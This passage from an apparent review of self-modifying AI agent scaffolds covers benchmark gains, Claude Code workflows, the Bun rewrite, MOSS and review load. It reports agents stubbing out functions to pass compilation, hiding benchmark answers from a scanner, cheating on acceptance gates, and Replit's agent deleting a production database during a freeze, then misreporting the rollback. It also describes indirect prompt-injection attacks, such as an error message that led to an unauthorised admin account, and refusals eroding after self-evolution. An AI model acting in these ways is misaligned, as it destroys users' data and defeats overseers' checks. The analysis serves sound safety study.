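| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Scaffolds built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, 16.6 points, and Gemma the least, 6.2. About 13 of Sol's points came from search tasks, for which it built the web search and page-reading tools that the starting scaffold lacked. It gained only 3.2 points on office tasks. On general tasks, it beat the human-built scaffold by only two tasks out of 64. As in the earlier comparisons, the best models' final scaffolds performed close to those built by engineers.

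The different jobs may explain why the range here was 6.2 to 16.6 points when Lin and colleagues found little difference between writers. Writing a skill means describing a procedure, whereas these models had to program web tools, handle errors and decide over many rounds what to try next.

Several models found their best version early and then made it worse. Huang and colleagues examined three of the weaker ones in detail:

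| Model | Best score on the 160 visible tasks | Score of the submitted version | Score on the 448 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 (round 10) | 45.4 (round 18) | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 (round 3) | 42.6 (round 15) | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 (round 13) | 45.9 (round 13, restored) | 38.7 |

In round 15, Qwen added a faulty check that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired most of the damage but attributed the remaining loss of 4.3 points largely to chance, although the scores of three identical versions of its scaffold had differed by only 2.2 points. DeepSeek dismissed its best result as an outlier without retesting that version. Both could have gone back to the earlier code, as Kimi did.

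Restoring the best version didn't give Kimi an advantage on new tasks, where it scored the lowest of the three models, by less than a point. The highest of many scores on the same 160 tasks is partly luck, so the scaffold that earned it may not be the best. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max both scored higher on the new tasks when Huang and colleagues doubled their search time from 24 to 48 hours and their number of rounds from 10 to 20.

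Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they cannot tell whether a one-point difference between models is due to chance. Their new tasks also come from the same five benchmarks as the visible ones. Sol's scaffold classifies each task and applies separate instructions for each type, including different ones for each of the two office benchmarks. Such a scaffold can do well on new tasks from those benchmarks without being better at office work in general. RRSI's tests on other benchmarks are stricter in this respect.

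The evidence that the scaffolds transfer between models is also weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment with two other solvers and found overall gains each time, but each solver got a new search and its own scaffold. The results show that a model can improve scaffolds for several solvers, but not that one finished scaffold works for all of them. The gains were also uneven. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, while the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

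An agent may also find the answers instead of working them out. The benchmark's sandbox keeps the answers away from the solver, and a scanner checks the pages the solver retrieves for known benchmark material. In the run with MiniMax M3, a later audit found attempts to hide such material from the scanner. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero, so they do not contribute to M3's reported gain of 11.7 points.

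### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test uses tasks that influenced neither the change nor the decision to keep it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) tries to separate reusable gains from overfitting in 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. It applies this standard strictly to Meta-Harness. It keeps the scaffold that scored best during the search and the one that scored best on separate validation tasks, then tests both on a third set.

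How different the new tasks should be depends on what the developer wants to know. SymPy's test command is useless in Django, but that does not matter to somebody who works only on SymPy. That person should test the change on later SymPy issues, including ordinary ones that were not picked for having the problem the change is meant to fix. A claim that an agent has become better at programming has to be tested on other projects and benchmarks.

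A test has to run the unchanged scaffold on the same tasks during the same period. Xia and colleagues ran theirs alongside the evolved one, so a change in the tools or the grading could not be mistaken for an improvement in the scaffold. The comparison also shows whether there was a problem to fix. In five of Treude and Baltes's tests, the problem rarely or never arose under the old scaffold. Without the old scaffold's sessions, the absence of the problem under the new one could have looked like a success.

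Both versions need repeated runs, and the number depends on what the test measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 80% to 85%, an ordinary significance test needs about 900 independent runs of each version. Few developers will pay for that to check one line in an instruction file. Counting a specific action can take far fewer runs. Five sessions of each version were enough to show that the SymPy instruction worked. Detecting that the same file slowed the agent down requires a separate measure, such as time or cost. Testing a method of self-modification also requires repeating the whole search, because a second search may produce a different scaffold.

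Equal compute matters because a scaffold can raise its score just by using more compute. If an agent solves a task half the time, two independent attempts and a reliable way of choosing between them would raise its success rate to 75%. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a feature of this kind to itself. The feature may be useful, but people could add it to any scaffold in an afternoon. A fair comparison would give the old scaffold as many tokens as the new one uses, for instance through extra attempts. None of the four main studies here includes such a comparison. Lin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues set the same limits for old and new scaffolds, but a new scaffold can still use more compute within those limits.

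The last requirement is a rule for removing changes that do not help. Saved instructions can go out of date, and a list of failing tests becomes wrong as soon as somebody fixes one of them. RRSI's rule of removing parts without a recent gain is a reasonable start, but when one proposal contains several edits, each edit gets credit for the whole result. If the SymPy file had reduced the number of failed tasks, the instruction to run style checks would have stayed even if only the test command had helped. Testing one edit at a time, as RRSI does in its final rounds, avoids this problem. For the SymPy file, that would mean running the same issues with only the test command, and keeping the style-check instruction only if its benefits were worth the extra time.

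## Deployed systems and how people approve, inspect and reverse their changes

Researchers can discard a bad scaffold change, but in a deployed product the change acts on somebody's codebase or messages, so people need a way to approve it, see what it does and undo it. Two systems from May 2026 handle this differently. Claude Code's dynamic workflows let the model write a program that directs multiple agents on one job, while MOSS lets an agent rewrite the source code it runs on.

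### How a dynamic workflow runs

In an ordinary session, Claude decides turn by turn which subagents to start, and every result enters its context window. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes an alternative in which Claude first writes a JavaScript script that starts and coordinates the agents. The script holds the loop, the branches and the intermediate results, and Claude sees only the final answer. The blogger laiso, in *ultracode and Dynamic Workflows*, compares this to Cloudflare's Code Mode but says the goal here is not to save tokens.

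For the migration of the 40 callers, a workflow could look like this:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: "migrate-get-rows",
  description: "Move callers to iter_rows and check every file"
};
const verdict = {
  type: "object",
  properties: { ok: { type: "boolean" }, problem: { type: "string" } },
  required: ["ok", "problem"]
};
let todo = args.map(file => ({ file, problem: "none known" }));

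for (let round = 1; round <= 3 && todo.length > 0; round++) {
  const checks = await pipeline(todo, async ({ file, problem }) => {
    await agent(`Use iter_rows in ${file}. Earlier problem: ${problem}`);
    return agent(`Look for a bug in the change to ${file}. Run its tests.`,
                 { schema: verdict });
  });
  todo = todo
    .map(({ file }, i) => ({ file, ...(checks[i] ?? { problem: "no result" }) }))
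    .filter(item => !item.ok);
}
log(`Files still failing: ${todo.length}`);
```

The user supplies the list of files as `args`. For each file, one agent makes the edit, and a second agent, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, looks for a bug. If the editing agents overlook the two calls to `len(rows)`, two checks fail, and the second round passes a description of each problem to a new agent. The job then takes 80 agents in the first round and four in the second, for a total of 84.

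The script cannot read files or run commands itself. It can only start agents, which do so with the session's tools. According to zby's *Ingest*, a run can have at most 16 agents working at once and 1,000 in total, and it cannot ask the user anything during the run. Someone who wants to approve each stage has to run it as a separate workflow. The script can choose which model an agent uses and whether the agent gets its own copy of the codebase, but the runtime, the permission rules and the limits on agents stay as people set them.

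A workflow is an executable plan that, by default, does not affect later tasks. A user who likes the result can save the script as a command for later sessions. The saved script is a lasting addition to the scaffold, written by the model and accepted by a person.

### Resuming a run, and why the clock is off

Inside a workflow, `Date.now()`, `Math.random()` and `new Date()` without arguments all cause an error because they could prevent saved results from being reused when an interrupted run resumes. The runtime resumes by starting the script again from the top and returning the saved result for each agent call that finished last time with the same prompt. If the first prompt contained the current time, it would differ on every restart, and that agent and all later ones would have to run again. A script that needs a date can receive it through `args`.

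Claude Code writes each run's script to a file, which a person can read, compare with an earlier version, edit and run again. When someone reruns an edited script, the runtime reuses results up to the first agent whose prompt has changed, then reruns that agent and every agent that starts after it. Rewording the bug-finding prompt in the example would rerun the first check and everything after it, including completed edits. A failed agent has the same effect. If agents A, B, C and D start in that order and B fails, a restart reuses A's result and reruns the other three.

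Until version 2.1.305 of Claude Code, a script that ran more than one agent per item, as this one does, could rerun finished agents even if nobody had edited the script. Anthropic notes that when an agent stalls and starts over, any files it had already changed stay changed. The restarted agent can then repeat an edit. Replacing `get_rows` twice does no harm, but an agent told to raise a version number by one might raise it by two.

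### Anthropic's reasons, and an outside test

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving the plan into a script. In a long session Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when judging them. It also loses details of the request over many turns, especially when the scaffold summarises the conversation.

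A loop over a list is a good remedy for stopping early because it visits every item, although an agent can still do its item badly. Separate reviewers should help with the second problem, but a reviewer that runs on the same model may overlook the same things as the author. The third remedy, starting each agent with a short, fresh prompt, depends on the script, because the agent doesn't receive any requirement that the script leaves out. Anthropic illustrates these benefits with examples but does not compare workflows with ordinary sessions on the same tasks.

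Anthropic also advises against workflows for most ordinary coding because they can use far more tokens. The blogger mejba reports a single run that used about 5 million input tokens. Claude Code shows a warning, but does not stop the run, when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The 84-agent migration would trigger this warning. Users can set a token limit in the prompt.

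*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models manage other agents, using its own scaffold rather than Claude Code. Twelve models each managed the same pool of subagents through 258 rounds of work in areas such as law, medicine and engineering. The managing model could write workflow scripts and chose which tools and folders each subagent could use. It had to delegate because it could read only text and part of the files.

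Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 74.4% of the rounds. Every model gave its subagents too much access. Even under the best model, subagents opened on average fewer than half of the files their manager made available. Some excess is reasonable, because nobody knows beforehand which files a search will need, but each unnecessary file is one more that a faulty agent could damage. Paying more for the managing model improved results only slightly. On a score that multiplies task success by the quality of management, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 46.4 for $1.70 and GPT-5.5 got 51.0 for $43.30.

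### The Bun rewrite

The most thoroughly documented use of dynamic workflows is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code depends on it. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, whereas Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Sumner, who created Bun and has worked for Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025.

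Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. Later workflows went through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions.

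The workflows needed close supervision. Two minutes into the first large run, agents sharing a copy of the codebase began interfering with one another by running git commands that set aside or discard uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the workflow. Later, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to make the code compile, and they wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Each correction changed the process rather than a single file, which is close to revising a scaffold after feedback. But a person noticed each problem and requested the change, so the system did not evolve itself by Zhou and colleagues' criteria.

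The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed a year. The newsletter writer Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams could repeat this if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code well and an extremely robust test suite, and are willing to spend a lot on tokens. Nobody ran the same translation without dynamic workflows, so it is unclear how much the workflows contributed. Without them, Sumner would have written the coordinating software by hand.

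Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the share of passing tests as 99.8%, while Sumner's later account has every test passing on six platforms before the merge on 14 May. The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages:

```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)           // Zig: always adds the file
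debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)    // Rust: does nothing in release builds
```

This is a simplified version of the real code. Rust removes the second line from the version users receive, so that version never adds the file. The debug version, which developers use, worked. A reviewer comparing the two programs side by side could easily approve such a line.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the Zig version had many bugs despite passing the same tests, so passing them cannot justify shipping a million lines that nobody has reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's developers, but the regressions support the point about the tests, which is sound. Sumner had other safeguards besides the tests. Two agents reviewed every line, Sumner read much of the code, and Rust's compiler checks for many of the memory errors that the tests had missed.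 The compiler's checks are weaker in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe". Kelley also points out that Sumner does not report how long the new version takes to compile, and that much of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate engineering work.

The Rust version of Bun works well enough for wide use. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of Bun's Rust files in a copy of Claude Code. The first stable release of the Rust version followed later that summer. Prisma, which runs Bun in its hosting service, found that this version behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's own conditions. Prisma adds that the unsafe code still needs auditing and the translated code needs review, in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

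### MOSS: replacing the agent that is running

A workflow leaves Claude Code unchanged, whereas MOSS edits the scaffold of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. Cai and colleagues designed MOSS to start from failures in real use instead of a benchmark score.

A scheduled job scans new conversations and adds passages with weak results to a batch. Users can add to the batch too, by telling the agent that they are unhappy with an answer. By default, a batch closes when it has eight passages. Once somebody starts the process, MOSS goes through seven stages, which it can repeat:

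1. **Locate:** find the part of the source code behind the failures.
2. **Plan:** identify the cause and specify a fix.
3. **Plan-Review:** approve the plan or send it back.
4. **Implement:** write the fix as a single git commit.
5. **Code-Review:** check the commit against the plan.
6. **Task-Evaluate:** score the new version's answers on four to seven points per task.
7. **Verdict:** decide whether the batch is fixed, needs more work, or is beyond what the model or the scaffold's architecture can handle.

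An outside coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex does the work in each stage, while ordinary code in MOSS sets the order of the stages. Before the sixth stage, MOSS builds the new version and starts it in temporary containers that cannot access the running assistant or its data. The new version then attempts the tasks from the batch several times, which can reveal faults that are hard to find by reading code, such as two parts of the program acting in the wrong order.

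If the verdict is positive, MOSS notifies the user through the chat and waits. The verdict is also positive when the scores have not improved for several rounds, so a user may receive a request to approve a version that fixes only part of the batch. The user can ask the agent for the plan, the code changes and the scores before deciding.

The command `moss evo apply` applies the update. The user usually asks the agent to run it, but the agent has shell access and could in principle run it without being asked. Unless a separate permission rule blocks the command, consent then depends on the agent following its instructions.

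After approval, a program outside the container replaces the old version with the new one and watches it for up to 90 seconds. Every five seconds, it checks that the container is running and has recently sent a signal, and that two status commands work. If all the checks succeed three times in a row, it confirms the update. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record so that a faulty update request cannot make it restore the wrong one.

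These checks only establish that the assistant is running, so a version that starts normally but gives worse answers would pass. The user's conversations, memory and login details are stored outside the container and carry over to the new version, so restoring the old version would not undo any changes the new one had made to them.

In the published test, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result covers only four tasks, which are Chinese and English versions of the same two. One required the agent to check whether support tickets had met their deadlines, and the other to trace why restocking jobs had failed.

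| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Support deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Each figure is an average of three attempts, and a score of 0.75 counts as a pass. Only the English restocking task had a passing average. Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks to produce the change and to test it, so the result does not show that the new version is better at other tasks. Their test also approved the update automatically, so it provides no evidence about how people use the consent step.

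The change was small, adding 177 lines across three files. OpenClaw had been combining several lookups in one shell command, which mixed up the results. The new code blocks such commands and steers the agent towards separate calls. In this case, self-modification made the agent behave more like a fixed tool-calling agent. The block may have been right for these tasks, but on others it could prevent the kind of batching that helped in the experiments with generated code.

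### One call, one script or a new agent

The designs differ in what a person is asked to approve.

| Unit of approval | Easier to see | Harder to see | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | The exact file, text or command | Whether the calls add up to a sensible change | Reversing one action |
| One script | The order of work, the stopping rule and whether a check exists | Which actions the agents will take | Reversing all their edits, plus any effects outside the codebase |
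| A change to the agent | The altered code and its test results | What the agent will do differently on later tasks | Restoring the old version and finding the work the new one did |

With fixed tool calling, the migration takes 45 calls, and a cautious user could approve each one. Each request is easy to understand, but many people would probably stop reading after 20 nearly identical edits. They also couldn't tell from any single request that `iter_rows` will break `len(rows)`.

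With a workflow, the user can approve the whole job at once. Claude Code shows a prompt that lists the planned phases and lets the user run the script, view it or cancel. The user can also turn off the prompt within a project for a named workflow, such as a saved one, but not for a script that Claude has just written. The permission mode determines whether the prompt appears, except when another program runs Claude Code without a user present. The prompt never appears then, so permission rules, an automatic classifier or the calling program has to approve the launch.

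Even after a user approves the script, each tool call its agents make goes through the same permission checks and sandbox as any other call in the session. The security company PromptArmor stresses that if the session's approval mode allows sensitive commands or changes outside the project folder, the agents can make them too.

Eighty-four agents could produce hundreds of permission requests. Anthropic therefore suggests allowing the necessary tools before a long run, and its launch post recommends auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agents' actions. The person then approves the outline, while the rules and the classifier approve individual steps. This may be safer than having a tired person click "yes" hundreds of times, but it depends on how good they are.

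Anthropic has added two protections against mistaking other text for a user's request. In auto mode, the classifier does not treat a prompt written by the script as a request from the user. The keyword `ultracode`, which tells Claude to write a workflow, works only when a person types it, so a stranger cannot start a workflow by putting the word in a comment on a code change.

Codex has traditionally relied more on operating-system restrictions, while Claude Code relies more on layers of review. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 11 agents, describes this as the main remaining difference between the two. Operating-system restrictions work even if nobody understands the script, but they do not protect the files that the agents are allowed to edit.

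A change to the agent is the hardest to judge because it affects tasks that nobody has seen yet. A reviewer might well have approved the flawed `migrate` tool after it ran successfully on the 40 callers, or the lists of failing tests that saved so little work in Treude and Baltes's study. Test results on other tasks would help a reviewer predict the effects of such a change more than another look at the code would.

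### Version history and its limits

Git can track all three kinds of change, record who made each one, and restore earlier files. In the Bun rewrite, agents made 6,502 commits, so developers can trace an error to a particular step. MOSS puts each attempted fix in one commit and keeps the last working version of the program.

Saved workflows can also go into git. Claude Code can store them in the project's `.claude/workflows/` folder, so everyone who clones the project gets them, and a team can review a workflow once and use it many times. But both the option to skip the prompt and the rule that allows a particular saved workflow identify the workflow by name. Someone could later edit the script without changing its name, so the team needs to review changes to this folder as carefully as changes to its other code.

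Git can restore a file, but it cannot unsend an email or recover a database record that an agent deleted. Self-modification adds another problem. If an agent introduces a fault into its own `migrate` tool and runs ten migrations before anyone notices, restoring the previous tool prevents further bad migrations, but somebody still has to find and repair the first ten. This would be easier if the scaffold recorded which version of the agent made each commit.

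### Whether code makes review easier

Plans in code are arguably easier to inspect than plans in prose. A developer can see from the example workflow's roughly 25 lines that it checks every file, stops after three rounds and reports how many files still fail. The runtime follows those lines exactly, whereas a model may depart from a plan written in English. The developer can also compare two versions of the script line by line, which is much quicker than reading the records of 84 agents.

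Claude Code's scripts also cannot access files or the network directly, so a reader can concentrate on which agents a script starts and what instructions it gives them. A shell script can access both directly, and Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for what it will do.

The opposing argument is that the script leaves the important decisions to the agent. A developer who reads the line "Look for a bug in the change" knows that a check will take place, but not whether the agent will do it well. If the agent wrongly returns `ok: true`, the script removes the file from its list and the final message does not mention a problem. Reviewers can learn from experience what usually goes wrong with a fixed set of tools, but they have little chance to do so with scripts written for a single task.

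The amount of code agents produce also limits how much of it people can inspect. The Bun rewrite added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year. Sumner mostly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences and read samples of the code alongside the original. This method is reasonable for a translation because the old program shows what the new one should do, but a new feature has no such reference.

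Code makes an agent's plan easier to review but does little to make the result easier to review, so a team that approves a clear script still needs another way to judge its output.

### What happens when code arrives faster than people can read it

According to its product documents, Claude Code has an approval prompt, a view of the raw script, permission checks, limits on agents and a switch that lets administrators turn workflows off. The documents do not report how well these controls work, for example how often users open the script before approving it or how many harmful actions the classifier stops. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS's automatic rollback in detail, but their test did not include an update that failed its health checks.

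The best available evidence on review load comes from ordinary code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal to use AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The developers mainly used Cursor and later Claude Code. The study does not cover self-modifying agents or the approval of workflow scripts.

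By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed in three ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The trend suggests that people responded to the extra work by looking less closely, although a reviewer can read the code and still approve it without comment.

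*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) provides a possible explanation. In interviews, 24 developers with heavy review loads said the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Most respondents to a separate survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), also reported more pull requests to review, along with low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Some companies have deliberately dropped human review. *Level Up!* quotes StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

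Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have caught many errors that people would have found. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and they cover one company with generous budgets for AI tools. He and colleagues take the results as evidence only against a sudden fall in quality.

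Light review may be less suitable for scaffold changes than for ordinary pull requests. A bad pull request usually affects one part of a product, and its author or a user may notice, whereas a bad scaffold change can affect every pull request the agent writes afterwards. But scaffold changes should be far less frequent, so a team that cannot read all the code its agents write could still read every change to the agents themselves, especially if it limits how often they can change.

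Researchers could test these controls by planting faults in workflow scripts and scaffold changes, then counting how many people catch before approval. The test should include long scripts and busy reviewers, since a control that works for a careful reader may fail when someone is reviewing their fortieth request of the day.

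## Failure reports and security studies

Coding agents have damaged real projects, and researchers have provoked further failures in tests. Some of these failures do not require self-modification. An agent with fixed tools can delete the wrong data, and one that writes programs can also turn text from an untrusted source into commands. When an agent saves changes to itself, a flaw can also return in later tasks, and a bad change can pass the acceptance gate by exploiting a weakness in its test.

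### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building apps by describing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to the live system. The agent later wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that covers database changes.

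Neither account mentions any change to the agent's scaffold. The agent could run commands on the production database, and it ran a destructive one. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model rather than a limit on its tools. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed test data instead of production data.

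The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent was wrong about the rollback, and a model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted.

### What incident reports can establish

The Replit case shows that an agent with fixed tools can still be unsafe, but neither it nor larger collections of reports show how often such failures happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the project behind *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathered 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, such as complaints on GitHub. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions and 24 self-modification.

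These reports don't show that self-modification is less risky than fixed tool-calling. Far fewer people use self-modifying agents, and nobody knows how many sessions of either kind the reports were drawn from. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a saved tool that silently skips a check. Nobody verified the reports, and a language model assigned the categories. Comparing failure rates would require a count of all sessions with each design, on similar work, and an equally thorough search for failures in both.

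*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has a similar limit. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests but leaves out some of the cheating attempts found there. The list can still help people choose safeguards. In the incidents METR analyses, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

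### When tool output shapes the next program

If an outside MCP server supplies `find_callers` in the migration example and the call fails, the scaffold adds the server's error message to the prompt the model uses to write its next script. Whoever controls the server can therefore put instructions in the message that the model may follow, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

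Besides comparing the cost of tool calls and code, Felendler and colleagues analysed this risk. They assumed that an attacker could control any text that reaches the agent, including file names, tool descriptions, results and error messages, but not the sandbox or the scaffold's own logic. They arrived at 16 classes of attack:

| Phase | Classes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | Misleading file or tool names distort the plan |
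| Writing the program | 2 | Outside text or a false error message steers the code |
| Running the program | 3 | A tool's output alters a later command, sometimes in a disguised form |
| Returning the result | 3 | False values, malformed responses or false permissions mislead later decisions |
| Effects on the computer | 6 | The program runs arbitrary code, misuses system functions, leaks data, reads forbidden files, exhausts resources or tries to leave the sandbox |

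The first ten classes are ways of influencing the agent. The six in the last row are kinds of damage that can follow a successful attack, so the total of 16 overstates the number of separate ways to attack the agent.

Felendler and colleagues tested one class from each of the first four phases. They built a database server with tools for running queries, managing users and granting access to doors. In each test, they changed only the part the attacker would control. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave consistent results.

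| Source of the attack | Worked with tool calls | Worked with code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a file describing the tools | Yes | Yes | The agent returned the wrong records and reported success |
| Contradictory instructions for a tool | Yes | Yes | The agent kept trying without finishing |
| False data from a tool | No | Yes | A question about one person returned another person's records |
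| Text in an error message | No | Yes | The agent created an unauthorised administrator account |

None of the four attacks had to break out of the sandbox, because each used only actions that the agent's permissions allowed. The false data would also have been hard to catch in a code review, since the program itself was correct.

The two attacks that worked only with code may be less specific to code than the table suggests. An agent that makes separate calls could also copy a plausible but false value into its next request, and its scaffold also returns error messages to the model. Felendler and colleagues argue that an ordinary agent treats an error as information, whereas their code-writing agent responds by generating and running a new program. That program can take several actions before the model or a person sees any result, while separate calls give somebody a chance to step in after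 each one.

The proposed defence adds checks before, during and after the code runs. Before the model writes any code, a second model looks for instructions hidden in the tool names and descriptions, and warns the user if it finds any. A scanner checks the finished program for dangerous operations, and a sandbox limits what it can reach. Afterwards, the second model checks whether the result or error message fits the user's request, and keeps it out of the agent's prompt if it doesn't.

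This defence blocked all four attacks in every trial. Felendler and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works and could write text to get past the second model. The result covers the defence as a whole, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. The scanner and the sandbox probably did little, because these four attacks used permitted operations. A team would need to know how often the second model stops harmless work, because users may learn to dismiss its warnings if many are false alarms.

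### Flaws that return in later tasks

An agent that saves its tools can carry a flaw into later work even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and sometimes harmful results.

Researchers tested saved tools with 25 pairs of similar tasks, each built around a different security weakness. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool it wrote for it. The second task made the weakness matter, for instance because the new archive might contain a file path that leads outside the folder. Another model judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

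Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o, though a single case changes a model's rate by four percentage points. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool itself had a security flaw. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting tools when an agent saves them would therefore miss almost half of these failures.

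In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients. Like the saved `migrate` tool, this tool didn't cover everything its new task required, but in this case the mistake exposes personal data.

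Shao and colleagues chose second tasks that would expose a weakness, so the 65.5% is not a failure rate for ordinary work. It also does not isolate the effect of saving tools, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake. Saving a tool matters most when it spreads one mistake over many tasks, which a test with only two tasks cannot measure.

Agents were also poor at judging whether outside code was safe. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the 371 samples. When prompted to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69.0%.

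Two other experiments measured whether saved changes made agents more willing to write harmful code. In the first, a search method called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming exercises, using Qwen2.5-72B. In the second, a coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write malicious programs. They also tried adding a sentence to each prompt, telling the first agent to consider safety and the second to treat its memories as references only.

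| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Saved strategies | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at a task and then combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, so refusals, which contain little detail, were usually left out. If the attempts were independent and an answer with code was always chosen over a refusal, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 0.363³, or about 5%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed.

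The Darwin Gödel Machine's feature for choosing among several attempts is similar, and an acceptance gate based only on coding scores would keep it without measuring any effect on refusals. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, states the general point as "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". A developer who wants an agent to keep refusing harmful requests has to include such requests in the gate. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a benchmark that tests whether a skill written after an earlier success is unsafe in a later task.

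### Cheating on the gate

A gate can also fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that raised its score on a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated, so this kind of failure can occur without signs of wider misconduct.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The estimates are rough, and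 the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but this uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models.

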